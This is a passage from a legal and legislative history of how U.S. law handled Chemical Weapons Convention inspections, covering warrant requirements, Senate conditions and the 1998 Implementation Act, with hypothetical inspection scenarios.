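- The business has a reduced expectation of privacy.
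- The public interest outweighs the intrusion.
- The law limits inspectors enough to take the place of a warrant.

Gray thought the treaty met all four. He would still have required a warrant to inspect private homes, because he believed any place that could make a significant quantity of chemical weapons would be larger than a home.

Gray reasoned that the danger of chemical weapons reduces the privacy society owes to business owners. Hersey and Ventura called this circular, because the government could then weaken the Fourth Amendment simply by pointing to a serious enough danger. A court would also have to adopt the new exception first, and the treaty's deadline could pass while it was deciding.

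Gray had some support in *Dewey*, where the Supreme Court accepted that danger, and not just a long history of regulation, can justify inspections without a warrant. But *Dewey* concerned mines, which are dangerous even when their owners obey the law. A soap factory is a chemical weapons threat only if the accusation against it is true. Gray's assumption about homes is also doubtful, because the weapons laboratory in the estimate that Yoo cites would be only about the size of a modest house.

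Law review articles on the problem continued to appear after the Senate approved the treaty, including Greenlee (1998), *The Fourth Amendment and Facilities Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Roger Pilon, a constitutional scholar at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to the exception for closely regulated industries itself, calling it "pernicious to the core". He told the subcommittee that the Fourth Amendment requires a disinterested person to find facts that justify each search. Under the exception, an agency can avoid that requirement by regulating an industry heavily and then using its own regulations as the reason to search. Pilon's reading is close to the amendment's text. But if courts accepted it, they would also have to give up most administrative warrants, and with them routine health and safety inspections. The Supreme Court had been moving the other way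 since 1967.

### Whether an owner could go to court first

The bills also barred courts from issuing injunctions to stop inspections before they began. Supporters feared that a lawsuit could delay an inspection past the treaty's deadlines and put the United States in breach. Kellman and Tanzman, who had worked together on the 1992 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, recommended such a ban in 1994. An owner would instead sue for damages after an unconstitutional search.

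The drafters cited three precedents for the ban, and Hersey and Ventura answered each:

- The Norris-LaGuardia Act limited injunctions in labor disputes, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1938. But judges could still issue one if the person asking for it proved, among other things, that he would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm.
- In *Yakus v. United States* (1944) the Court upheld a law that stopped ordinary courts from ruling on wartime price controls. Congress had set up a special court to hear those challenges.
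- *Battaglia v. General Motors* (1948), an appeals court decision, upheld a law that closed the courts to certain claims for overtime pay. The judges added that Congress must respect the Fifth Amendment when it limits the courts' powers.

In each of these cases, Congress had left people some way to defend their constitutional rights. Hersey and Ventura argued that the chemical weapons bill left them none, because a suit for damages would probably fail. American courts cannot normally hear a case against a foreign government. OPCW inspectors have diplomatic immunity unless the organization's director-general waives it. The U.S. government had agreed to pay for some wrongs by its employees, but not for those that involve official discretion, and the American escorts could claim their own immunity.

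Kellman and Tanzman thought Congress could fix this by agreeing to let owners sue the government. Pilon replied that this treats the right to refuse an unlawful search as something the government can buy. He asked whether supporters would also let Congress restrict speech as long as it paid the speaker.

The ban matters much less if officials must first get a warrant from a judge who can refuse it. The owner would not be heard before the judge decided, but neither, normally, are people whose homes the police search for evidence of a crime. The objection remains serious where officials can enter without a warrant, or where the judge must approve whatever they submit.

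### Trade secrets and loopholes

Rotunda raised two problems that the other critics touched on only briefly. One was the theft of trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. Rotunda argued that the United States would owe compensation if an inspector it had let in stole a company's formula. The convention provides no such compensation. It lets a government shield confidential information unrelated to the convention, but Rotunda thought nearly everything of value in a chemical plant could count as related.

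A claim for compensation would be hard to prove, because the inspector might be home and beyond the reach of an American subpoena by the time a foreign rival began to use the formula. Rotunda thought the government should bear the cost if an inspector refused to testify, since it had let the inspector enter and leave the country. He also argued that the inspectors' lasting right to enter was itself a taking of property, even if they stole nothing. This second argument was harder to defend in 1998, because the main case he cited concerned cable television equipment permanently attached to a building.

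Rotunda also argued that the treaty's loopholes made its searches less reasonable. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia law that required candidates for certain state offices to pass a drug test, partly because the test was unlikely to catch anyone. Candidates chose the date and could stop taking drugs in time. Rotunda saw the same fault in the convention. During a challenge inspection, inspectors can check vehicles leaving the site but not personal passenger cars, even though a few drops of some chemical agents can kill. He also cited reports that Russia had designed new nerve agents to fall outside the treaty's lists.

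*Chandler* is a poor match, though. Georgia required the drug test without a warrant or any suspicion, and it had no evidence that its candidates used drugs. The case offers little guidance on a search that a judge has approved. Closing the loophole for passenger cars would also require searching employees' trunks, making the inspection more intrusive.

### Inspectors who hold no American office

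Yoo thought the Appointments Clause posed a deeper problem than the Fourth Amendment. Under that clause, in Article II of the Constitution, the president nominates federal officers and the Senate confirms them, although Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers alone. OPCW inspectors go through neither process.

Yoo based his argument on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a case about a new election commission. Congress had let its own leaders choose some of the commission's members. The Supreme Court held that the Appointments Clause covers "any appointee exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States". Yoo argued that this described the inspectors, because federal law would require owners to let them in and they would decide what to examine, whom to interview and where to take samples. The Secretariat would choose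 the site. If the inspectors found a violation, the owner could face criminal charges. Lower authorities had treated even tax inspectors and army chaplains as officers.

Yoo argued that the clause is meant to keep officials accountable. If federal agents abuse their power to search, the president can fire them, Congress can cut their budget and voters can remove the politicians in charge. None of them can discipline an OPCW employee. Yoo traced this concern to the Declaration of Independence, which accused George III of sending "Swarms of Officers to harass our People". Pilon also cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states and the people any power that the Constitution does not give the federal government. He argued that the people had never given Congress the power to hand its authority to foreign officials.

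Yoo did not think the problem was fatal. In the testimony that the Federalist Society published, he suggested three changes to the bill:

- American officials could carry out the search themselves. They would handle the equipment, take the samples and question employees, while the OPCW team watched and gave advice.
- The president or the secretary of commerce could appoint the inspectors as American officers. The Constitution does not require officers to be citizens, but anyone who also worked for a foreign government would need Congress's consent.
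- A judge could review the Secretariat's choice of site. If Congress allowed inspections without a warrant, the secretary of commerce could do so instead. Either would need a real power to refuse.

In his 1998 article, Yoo added two more options. The OPCW could sign contracts with plant owners, so that its right to enter came from the owner rather than from federal law, although this would not help with an owner who refused to sign. Congress could let the inspectors search under federal law but bar prosecutors from using the inspectors' findings against the owner.

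The Justice Department replied, in a memorandum that Yoo describes, that the clause applies only to people who already hold a position in the federal government. It cited three nineteenth-century cases on who counts as an officer. The word "appointee" in *Buckley* gives this reading some support. Yoo answered that under this reading Congress could escape the clause by giving federal power to outsiders. For example, it could have given the election commission's powers to Common Cause, a private campaign group.

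He also responded to the objection that state officials have long enforced federal law without a federal appointment. Those officials, he wrote, answer to voters in their own states and act under powers their states gave them.

Yoo showed that the department's rule would be too easy to evade, but he was less convincing on how much authority the inspectors would have. They cannot issue a warrant, break down a door, arrest anyone or fine a company. They report what they saw, and American officials decide whether to prosecute. Yoo accepted that members of a government advisory commission are not officers, even when they have great influence on policy. If Americans run the inspection, the OPCW team looks more like such a commission. His argument was strongest on the choice of site, because under the bill he testified about, officials did not have to ask a judge to review that choice.

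### What a warrant requirement would answer

Rotunda and Yoo asked Congress to require warrants. Section 305 of the 1998 Act required them, but warrants address only some of the objections.

| Objection | Effect of requiring a warrant |
|---|---|
| Inspectors could enter a private building without a judge's approval | Answered, if the judge is free to refuse |
| Chemical plants are not closely regulated | Answered, because officials no longer need that exception |
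| The treaty's loopholes make its searches unreasonable | Mostly answered, because a judge weighs the case for each search |
| Owners cannot get an injunction | Partly answered, because a judge rules first, but without hearing the owner |
| Foreign officials choose the site | Partly answered, because an American judge can reject the choice |
| Foreign officials carry out the search | Not answered, unless Americans do the searching |
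| Inspectors may steal trade secrets | Not answered |
| An administrative warrant does not require real probable cause | Not answered, except where officials get a criminal warrant |

A warrant requirement also creates a problem, because the judge may refuse to issue the warrant. Pilon thought this dilemma was inescapable, since the more Congress did to make the inspections constitutional, the less they could achieve. He was wrong about routine inspections, which a judge has little reason to refuse. His point is much stronger when the inspection is based on an accusation against an undeclared site.

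### A foreign tip without probable cause

Suppose a foreign government tells the OPCW that someone is making nerve gas in a disused paint factory in Ohio. The government says its source is reliable but will not describe it. The factory is not a declared site. The owner refuses to let anyone in, and no emergency justifies entering without a warrant.

Officials have at least five days between the first notice and the team's scheduled entry, so time is not the main difficulty. They need probable cause, because an accuser singled out the factory and they cannot get an administrative warrant by pointing to a neutral inspection plan. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether everything they know, including whether the informant is truthful and how the informant knows, adds up to a "fair probability" of finding evidence in the place to be searched. The police in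 that case had an anonymous letter accusing a couple of dealing drugs. The letter was not enough by itself, but the police had checked its predictions about the couple's travel and found them largely correct.

Hersey and Ventura thought a foreign accusation would usually fail this test. The treaty requires the accusing country to supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, but sets no standard of proof and does not require it to name its source. If the tip came from a spy, the country would probably withhold the details, so an American judge could not tell whether the spy was honest or had ever been inside the factory.

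They also noted that a warrant must describe what officials are looking for, while the accusation need only identify the site. This mismatch is easier to fix, because American officials write the warrant application and can list the equipment, chemicals and records that a nerve gas plant would need.

The officials can also check the tip, as the police did in *Gates*. They can look up who bought the chemicals, talk to former employees and take air samples from a public road. The OPCW team begins collecting data at the edge of the site within 12 hours of arriving, which can be days before it is due inside. If a sample contained traces of nerve agent, officials could take that to a judge. But a small, well-sealed laboratory may leave no trace outside, so clean samples may not distinguish it from an innocent factory.

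Several of the supporters' ideas would not help here. Kellman suggested that courts would be more tolerant of inspections that did not lead to criminal charges. As Pilon replied, an unjustified search violates the owner's rights whatever happens afterwards, and *Camara* had already extended the Fourth Amendment to inspections that were not meant to find evidence of crime. Yoo's proposal to keep the findings out of court might satisfy the Appointments Clause, but it would not give a judge any more reason to believe the tip. Paying the owner damages afterwards would not make the search lawful.

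Shiffrin accepted that some inspections would fail for this reason, but expected such failures to be rare. Hersey and Ventura thought they would ruin the treaty's verification system. If Iran kept inspectors out of a factory by citing the owner's rights, they wrote, Americans would assume that it was hiding something, and other countries would think the same of the United States. The seriousness of the problem depended on how often countries used challenge inspections, and Hersey and Ventura cited a forecast of 120 a year. At that rate, the United States could expect to face the problem sooner or later. If the evidence was too thin for a warrant, its officials could only try to persuade the owner to agree to a limited visit.

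## The Senate fight of 1996 and 1997

The Foreign Relations Committee sent the CWC to the full Senate on September 11, 1996, the day after Richard Shiffrin told a Senate subcommittee that officials would seek warrants. The committee had voted 13 to 5 for the treaty in April. The committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996) recommended approval with seven conditions and eleven declarations. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the committee, submitted the report although he opposed the treaty. Joe Biden, the committee's senior Democrat, could not recall Helms ever voting for an arms control agreement on the Senate floor.

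The Senate had scheduled its vote for that same month. Helms recounts in the Congressional Record (1997) that on the day of the vote, the White House asked to withdraw the treaty because it did not have 67 votes. He said the administration had ignored senators' doubts about how many countries would join, whether anyone could verify compliance, and what the treaty would cost business. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, had also raised concerns when Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, asked for his opinion, and wanted a treaty that was "effectively verifiable and genuinely global". Neither Helms nor Dole mentioned warrants when he looked back on the episode, so the Fourth Amendment probably did not stop the treaty in 1996.

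### Helms and the April deadline

The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it. That happened at the end of October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States. Senator Paul Wellstone, a Minnesota Democrat, listed the consequences of missing that date in the Congressional Record for April 24. The United States would have no seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for at least a year, and no Americans could work as inspectors until it joined. American exporters would immediately need extra paperwork for certain chemicals, and after three years they would be banned from selling some of them. Chemical manufacturers, most of whom supported the treaty, stood to lose as much as $600 million in sales.

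The deadline gave Helms a strong position because the treaty went back to his committee when a new Congress met in January 1997, and he could keep it there. He threatened to hold it until President Clinton agreed to reorganize the State Department, according to a newspaper article that Senator Ted Stevens placed in the Congressional Record. Clinton agreed. *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Moore, 1997), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the reorganization "too cheap an exchange for such a flawed treaty".

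Meanwhile, in early February, Clinton and Lott set up talks on the treaty itself between the administration and a task force of Republican senators. Biden and Helms also met with their staffs for more than 40 hours to negotiate over it.

### How 33 conditions became 28

Biden asked the treaty's opponents to list every objection. By his account, the list had 33 points, and he and Helms eventually agreed on conditions that addressed 28 of them.

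The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a volume of hearings from that April, contains an earlier list of 23 agreed conditions. The five missing from it deal with leaks of business information, foreign laboratories, a cap on American dues, tear gas and search warrants. These were probably the last five settled, and three of them protect companies that inspectors visit. Moore adds that the administration "was compelled to agree" to warrant language from Lott and Helms. Biden told the Senate that the treaty had never threatened the Fourth Amendment and that the new condition merely made this explicit. The White House took a long time to accept the condition, which suggests that it may have done more than that.

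On April 17 the Senate's leaders agreed to take the treaty out of Helms's committee and start the debate from a resolution that contained all 33 conditions. Supporters would have to remove the five disputed conditions by separate votes, and they could not offer milder versions. This helped the opponents, because a senator could vote to keep a reasonable-sounding condition and then vote for the treaty, knowing that the condition would prevent the president from ratifying it. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that if any one of four conditions survived, even 100 votes for the treaty would be meaningless.

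The Senate held two voice votes on the afternoon of April 23. According to the Congressional Record, it rejected the resolution with all 33 conditions, then reopened it and approved the 28 agreed conditions together. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who opposed the treaty, asked the clerks to record that he and several colleagues had voted for the full set. He explained in the Record that they wanted to show they favored a treaty with enough protections. Moore had recommended voting this way as an answer to anyone who accused a senator of being "in favor of poison gas".

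### What opponents said about inspectors

Helms opened the debate that day by warning that inspectors from China and Iran would "descend upon American businesses", go through confidential papers, question employees and take away samples "whenever they want to". He said American police would need a search warrant. But the resolution before the Senate, which Helms had negotiated, already required a warrant whenever an owner refused entry.

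Other opponents were more careful. One said in the Congressional Record that challenge inspections "may violate the fourth amendment" and pointed out that the treaty set no limit on their number. Moore acknowledged the compromise on warrants, but thought that companies with government contracts would have no right to object and could be searched without a warrant. The condition's text has no exception for contractors, so he could be right only about companies that had consented in advance, perhaps through a contract clause like the one Stockton and his co-authors recommended in 1992.

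Stevens, an Alaska Republican who had spent a month observing the early negotiations in Geneva, replied that approving the convention would not "amend the Constitution". He was correct, and the Supreme Court had said much the same in *Reid v. Covert*. But his reply left open what kind of warrant the owner of a chemical plant could expect, which the warrant condition specified.

Opponents also feared industrial espionage. Rod Grams, a Minnesota Republican, wanted the United States to refuse all inspectors from countries that sponsored terrorism, because he suspected they would look for classified or confidential information. Biden, whose home state of Delaware was the base of the chemical company DuPont, mocked the idea that inspectors would search DuPont's books and carry the secret of nylon back to Iraq. He said the convention's rules would prevent anyone from stealing trade secrets. That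 claim was too confident, since the Office of Technology Assessment had told Congress only that careful preparation could control the risk, and Biden himself had just negotiated a condition that would punish leaks.

The two sides were furthest apart on cost. The opponent who raised the Fourth Amendment put the direct cost to industry at more than $200 million a year and said that many small firms could not afford the annual reports. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, put the cost for the whole industry at between $250,000 and $2 million. Neither senator explained their figure. Moore cites a Commerce Department estimate that a business would spend between 2.9 and 9 hours on the paperwork for each chemical. If 10,000 plants each spent nine hours on one chemical, the paperwork would take 90,000 hours and cost about $4.5 million at $50 an hour. Some plants would have to report several chemicals,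 and receiving inspectors would cost extra. Boxer's estimate therefore looks too low, but paperwork alone would cost far less than $200 million.

Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who supported the treaty, thought its critics were contradicting themselves. They complained that it could not catch cheats and also that its inspections were too intrusive. "How can it be both too tough and not tough enough?" he asked. Both complaints could be true, because an inspection can take up an honest company's time and expose its secrets, yet still miss a small undeclared laboratory. Stricter inspections would catch more cheats but also burden honest firms more, and the critics did not say how they would balance the two.

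### Rogue states, verification and shared technology

Most of the floor debate concerned other objections. Helms summed up his case by saying the treaty was not global, could not be verified and would not work. Kyl said nine of the 14 countries suspected of having chemical weapons, including Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea, had not signed it. He also quoted a 1993 intelligence estimate that a determined country could defeat a challenge inspection at an undeclared site by using the delays and managed access the treaty allowed. In 1991, American negotiators had themselves asked for longer delays and limits on access.

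Helms called the sharing of technology "the key to this entire debate". Article X of the treaty provides for members to help one another defend against chemical weapons, and Article XI encourages trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes. Helms feared that Iran would use these articles to learn how American gas masks worked and to buy equipment for making poison gas. Supporters pointed to two of the agreed conditions. Condition 15 limited American help for countries such as Iran and Cuba to medical supplies. Condition 7 required the president to certify every year that the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that restrict chemical exports, was still effective.

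The five disputed conditions dealt mainly with these objections:

| Condition | What it demanded | Why supporters opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | Russia must ratify first and comply with earlier agreements | Hard-liners in the Russian parliament would control American policy |
| 30 | Iran, Iraq, Syria, Libya, North Korea, China and all state sponsors of terrorism must join first | Some of these governments might never join |
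| 31 | The United States must reject all inspectors from countries such as Iran and China | It could already reject individuals, and other countries would bar American inspectors in return |
| 32 | Members must delete Article X and amend Article XI | A single member could veto the change |
| 33 | The president must certify high confidence of detecting one metric ton of chemical agent within a year of a violation | Nobody could meet that standard |

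Of the five conditions, only Condition 31 concerned inspections on American soil, and only it would still have let the president ratify the treaty. Wellstone argued that it was poorly targeted, because it would have kept out every Chinese inspector but did not require the government to reject a known spy from another country.

On the morning of April 24 the senators met in secret for more than two hours. They then removed all five conditions in open session and approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

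### What moved the votes

The day before, Moore had put the treaty's chances at no better than even. He thought the result depended on Lott and on 10 or 12 undecided senators, most of them conservative Republicans. Supporters expected all 45 Democrats to vote yes, so they needed 22 of the 55 Republicans. In the end, 29 Republicans voted for the treaty, including Lott.

Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, provided the clearest evidence that the warrant condition helped. He said senators had been right to worry about private property, and that search warrants would now protect both private plants and government facilities such as the national laboratories. His reasons for voting yes included this protection and the fact that the United States was already destroying its own chemical weapons.

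Other evidence suggests that inspections did not decide the vote. Helms said that the treaty would never have reached the floor if the administration had not let American troops use tear gas to rescue downed pilots. Dole's statement endorsing the treaty, reproduced in the Congressional Record for April 23, praised the 28 conditions as a whole but specifically mentioned only rogue states and the sharing of information. The approaching deadline also put pressure on senators who disliked the treaty but did not want to leave the United States outside it.

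The objections to inspectors probably had most of their effect before the debate began, when the White House made concessions in response. After that, opponents could no longer truthfully say that foreigners would search American plants without a warrant, and they argued mainly about Russia, rogue states and technology. The treaty passed with seven votes to spare, so it would have failed if leaving out the warrant condition had led eight of the senators who voted yes to vote no. That is possible, but few senators said what had changed their minds.

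### The conditions on inspection

Five of the 28 conditions that the U.S. Senate (1997) adopted affect what happens when inspectors come to an American plant. Most of the others have little to do with inspections. They limit American payments to the OPCW, require reports on other countries or protect the Senate's powers, as Condition 25 does for future arms agreements.

Condition 12 states that nothing in the convention requires or authorizes any action that the Constitution forbids, "as interpreted by the United States". According to the explanation attached to the earlier list, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee volume, this is a statement of fact, because no treaty overrides the Constitution. The condition added little to American law. It also did not release the United States from its duties to other members, because the convention's Article XXII forbids reservations to its main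 articles. The gap that Rotunda noted for routine inspections therefore remained.

Condition 16 applies if the president finds persuasive information that an OPCW employee deliberately disclosed an American company's confidential information and that the company lost money as a result. The president must tell Congress within 30 days after the government receives the information about the leak. The OPCW's director-general then has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity so that the company can sue. If the director-general does not, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution to the OPCW's regular budget until the director-general waives the immunity or the company is satisfied. Condition 22 capped the American contribution at $25 million a year, so the penalty could reach about $12.5 million.

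This partly answered Hersey and Ventura's complaint that immunity would leave owners with nobody to sue. But the company gets none of the withheld money, and the condition does not cover careless leaks. The president also needs evidence that a particular employee was responsible.

Condition 18 required the president to certify, before ratifying, that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. A chemical sample can reveal how a company makes its product, and Biden said the rule would reduce the risk of foreign espionage. But other countries can copy the rule. If Iran did, samples from a suspicious Iranian plant would have to stay in Iran, and outsiders would find the analysis harder to trust.

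Condition 21 expressed the Senate's view that the Pentagon's On-Site Inspection Agency, which had escorted the Soviet inspectors in Utah, should be able to help any American facility prepare for an inspection if the owner agreed. This required a new law because the agency could work only at military and defense contractor sites at the time. A pesticide maker with no experience of foreign inspectors needed such help more than Hercules did.

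### A criminal warrant for every refused challenge inspection

Condition 28 contains the main protection for owners. Before ratifying the treaty, the president had to certify that officials would get a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection. They would need an administrative warrant from a federal magistrate judge for a routine inspection of a declared facility, and a criminal search warrant for any challenge inspection.

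The Justice Department had not thought the Constitution required as much as Condition 28 does. Seven months earlier, Shiffrin had considered an administrative warrant enough for a challenge inspection of a declared plant. His plan also allowed officials to enter without a warrant in an emergency, and Condition 28 makes no such exception.

| Inspection the owner refuses | Justice Department, 1996 | Condition 28, 1997 |
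|---|---|---|
| Routine, declared plant | Administrative warrant | Administrative warrant |
| Challenge, declared plant | Administrative warrant | Criminal warrant |
| Challenge, undeclared site | Possibly a criminal warrant | Criminal warrant |

Suppose a foreign government claims that a declared pesticide plant is secretly making nerve gas, but will not say how it knows. Under Shiffrin's plan, officials could have asked for an administrative warrant by showing that the plant was subject to challenge inspections and that the search would be reasonable. Under Condition 28, they need enough evidence to persuade a judge that they will probably find signs of a violation there. Without it, inspectors can still make a routine visit, but only to check what the company has declared. The plant's owner therefore has the same protection from an unsupported accusation as the owner of the disused paint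 factory in Ohio.

Hersey and Ventura object that challenge inspections follow no neutral plan, which supports the stricter rule. But the Senate could have left judges to decide which kind of warrant the Constitution required at a declared plant. By promising a criminal warrant in every case, it gave up inspections that the courts might have allowed.

The condition bound the president but did not give officials the power to enter a building, so Congress still had to pass a statute. In *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out all 28 conditions but added that they could not change how the Constitution divides authority. He did not object to the warrant requirement.

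The Senate was stricter with other countries than with the United States. Condition 10 states that the treaty serves American interests only if every member complies fully, "measured by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments". Condition 13 requires the president to seek an urgent challenge inspection of any country that appears to be violating the treaty in a way that threatens American security. Yet Condition 28 made challenge inspections harder to carry out in the United States, and a foreign government that wanted to keep inspectors out could cite it and say that its own courts required just as much evidence.

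## The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998

Congress passed the implementing legislation eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty, partly because it tied the bill to a dispute over Iran. The statute let officials seek the warrants that Condition 28 required, and it made chemical companies report what they produced.

The bill, S. 610, moved quickly at first. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on May 13, 1997, rewrote the text and sent it to the full Senate, which passed it by voice vote on May 23. Orrin Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the committee, described a negotiated bill that carried out the treaty and protected Americans' constitutional rights (Congressional Record, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, 1997). Joe Biden also supported it but hoped to change several provisions before it became law. The Congressional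 Research Service (2002), which advises Congress, reports that the committee's rewrite added the two provisions that most worried the treaty's supporters. One lets the president block inspections, and the other keeps chemical samples inside the United States.

Congress never made the changes Biden wanted. In November 1997 the House added the text of S. 610 to a bill that imposed sanctions on companies selling missile technology to Iran. Clinton opposed the sanctions, and a supporter said in the Congressional Record that the addition would make him take "a careful look" at the bill. The Senate passed the combined bill 90 to 4 in May 1998. The House agreed to the Senate's version on June 9, and Clinton vetoed it two weeks later, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1997*. In October Congress put the chemical weapons text, unamended, into a large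 spending bill, so House and Senate negotiators never met to revise it. Clinton signed the bill on October 21, 1998.

The delay made supporters less willing to wait for a better bill. The United States could not declare its chemical industry without a statute, so it had been violating the treaty for more than a year. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the treaty's first two years, reports that countries including Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States declared its plants. Pete Domenici had told the Senate in May 1997 that the bill "adequately serves" to carry out the treaty. A year later, in the Congressional Record's *Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1997* (1998), he called it "all wrong". He still voted for it, citing the American violation and the pressure on the chemical industry.

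### Notice and consent

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* made the State Department the "National Authority", the office that deals with the OPCW. Under section 303, no inspection can take place in the United States without the department's authorization. This partly meets Yoo's proposal that an American official should be able to reject the Secretariat's choice of site. But the Act sets no separate standard for giving or withholding authorization, and OPCW inspectors still carry out the inspections, which was Yoo's main objection.

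The State Department must give the owner and the operator written notice within six hours after the Secretariat announces a routine inspection, or as soon as possible after that. The notice includes the type of inspection, the reason for choosing the site, the start and end times, and the inspectors' names. For a challenge inspection, the department decides when to give notice and must pass on the accusing country's evidence or reasons where appropriate.

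Officials must then ask for consent. Under section 305, the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If one of them agrees, the inspectors need no warrant. A facility agreement cannot take away the right to refuse. The government must negotiate such an agreement for a Schedule 2 plant unless the owner and the Secretariat both think it unnecessary. It must also negotiate one for a Schedule 3 or other organic chemical plant if the owner asks. Owners can help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them.

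Congress also ruled out the approach that Stockton and his co-authors had recommended in 1992, which was to add a clause on chemical inspections to procurement rules. Section 102 forbids the government to make anyone waive a constitutional right for the purposes of the treaty in return for a contract or any other federal benefit. Section 308 repeats the ban in procurement law, though agencies may still inspect a contractor to check that it is fulfilling its contract. Moore had feared that contractors would have no right to object to foreign inspectors, but these two sections give them the same right as everyone else. Biden disliked the restriction because it limited the government's power to make contractors accept inspections.

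### The eight points of an administrative warrant

If the owner of a declared plant refuses a routine inspection, officials "may seek" a warrant and cannot enter until they have one. They are therefore free to drop the inspection instead. To get the warrant, they give a judge a sworn statement that covers eight points:

1. The treaty is in force for the United States.
2. The site has to report under the Act and is subject to routine inspection.
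3. The inspection has the proper purpose for that type of plant. At a Schedule 3 plant, the purpose is to check that its activities match its declaration.
4. The statement lists the areas, items and documents that the team will search or seize.
5. The inspection respects two yearly limits. Unless it is a Schedule 1 facility, the site must not have had "more than 1 routine inspection" that year. The visit must also not bring the national total for Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants above 20.
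6. The Secretariat chose the site by the treaty's rules. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, it must choose at random, giving weight to geographical spread and to what it knows about each site. For the more dangerous chemicals it considers the risk that the plant poses to the treaty.
7. The statement gives the earliest start and the latest finish.
8. The visit will last no longer than the treaty allows, unless the owner agrees.

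Domenici took the fifth point to mean one inspection per site each year, and complained that the treaty allowed two. He thought inspectors needed the second visit in case the first turned up something suspicious. But the literal wording permits a second visit, because a plant with one earlier inspection still meets the condition of having had no more than one. The national limit is clearer and makes routine visits very rare for most companies. If there were 10,000 plants in these groups, as the Office of Technology Assessment estimated, 20 visits a year would reach the average plant once in 500 years. Both limits apply only to warrants, so an owner can still agree to an extra inspection.

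The sixth point matters most for the Fourth Amendment. In *Barlow's* the government lost partly because it had not explained why its program covered that particular shop. If inspectors choose at random among declared plants, the government can give that explanation and a judge can check it.

Yoo had told the Senate that a warrant was legitimate only if the judge was free to refuse it. Under the Act, a judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant once the sworn statement covers all eight points. She can reject an incomplete application, but she cannot refuse because she thinks the visit unwise. Officials must also give her the Secretariat's reasons for choosing the site and any other appropriate information on whether the choice was reasonable, but reasonableness is not one of the eight points. She would still have to obey the Fourth Amendment and could probably refuse a plainly unreasonable search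 on that ground, though a random routine visit would rarely raise that question.

The judge hears only from the government, unless the government asks for the owner to take part. Rotunda had wanted owners to have a hearing before the search, as the quarry company in *Dewey* did, but the Act does not give them one.

### When refusal becomes an offense

Section 305 lets an owner refuse an inspection without a reason, but section 306 makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry for an inspection "authorized by this Act". The two sections are consistent only if an inspection becomes authorized once someone consents or a judge issues a warrant. On that reading, an owner may legally refuse the first request but commits an offense by keeping inspectors out after a judge issues a warrant.

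The bill's history supports this reading. Patrick Leahy, the committee's senior Democrat, explained in the Congressional Record that the original version could have punished an owner just for refusing consent. A Justice Department witness admitted that the section was "inelegant" and did not account for the warrant process the Senate had just agreed on. The committee rewrote it to protect every American's right to refuse.

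An owner who defies a warrant risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each day counts as a new violation. The version that senators had introduced set the maximum at $50,000. Anyone who knowingly breaks the rule can also go to prison for up to a year. Before the government imposes a civil penalty, the owner can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge and then appeal to a federal court. The government can also ask a district court to order the owner to comply.

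The Act is less clear about an owner who lets the inspectors in and then changes his mind. Section 306 also covers anyone who willfully disrupts an inspection, which could include him because the inspection was lawful when it began. But an owner who can refuse for no reason has a good argument that he can also withdraw his consent. Cautious officials would stop the inspection and get a warrant.

### A phosgene plant refuses a routine visit

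Suppose a company in Louisiana makes phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical that armies used as a choking gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. On Monday morning the Secretariat tells the State Department that it has selected the plant by computer, and by that afternoon the plant's manager has the written notice. If he refuses to admit the inspectors and gives no reason, he has not yet broken any law.

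Commerce Department officials can now ask a judge for a warrant. An executive order of June 1999 lets the secretary of commerce obtain and carry out certain warrants under the Act, as the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* notes. In their statement to the judge, the officials show that the company has declared its phosgene, that the Secretariat chose the plant at random and that no inspector has visited it this year. The visit would be the thirteenth this year to a Schedule 3 or other organic chemical plant. If the rest of the statement is in order, the judge must issue the warrant, but she could not do so if there had already been 20 such visits.

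The inspectors return on Wednesday with the warrant. If the manager keeps them out for three days, the company could owe up to $75,000, and he could face prosecution. If he lets them in, they can compare the equipment and production records with the company's declaration. They have no right to search for a nerve gas laboratory in an office building that the warrant does not mention.

### A warehouse named in a challenge

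The Act requires a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection if consent is refused, in keeping with Condition 28. Officials must give the judge the planned scope of the search, the inspectors' names, the accusing country's evidence or reasons (where appropriate), and any other evidence that someone has violated the Act.

Section 201 of the Act makes it a federal crime to make, own or use a chemical weapon, so evidence that a private person violated the treaty will normally also be evidence of a crime. But the warrant provision refers to any violation of the Act, and willfully failing to file a required report is also a violation. Officials who could prove that a company had hidden its purchases of a listed chemical might therefore get a warrant without proving that it had made a weapon.

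If a foreign government accused the tenant of an undeclared warehouse near Newark, New Jersey, of making mustard gas, the State Department would tell the tenant about the accusation and ask for consent to an inspection. If he refused, officials could not get an administrative warrant, even if Congress allowed one for challenge inspections, because the warehouse is not subject to reporting requirements.

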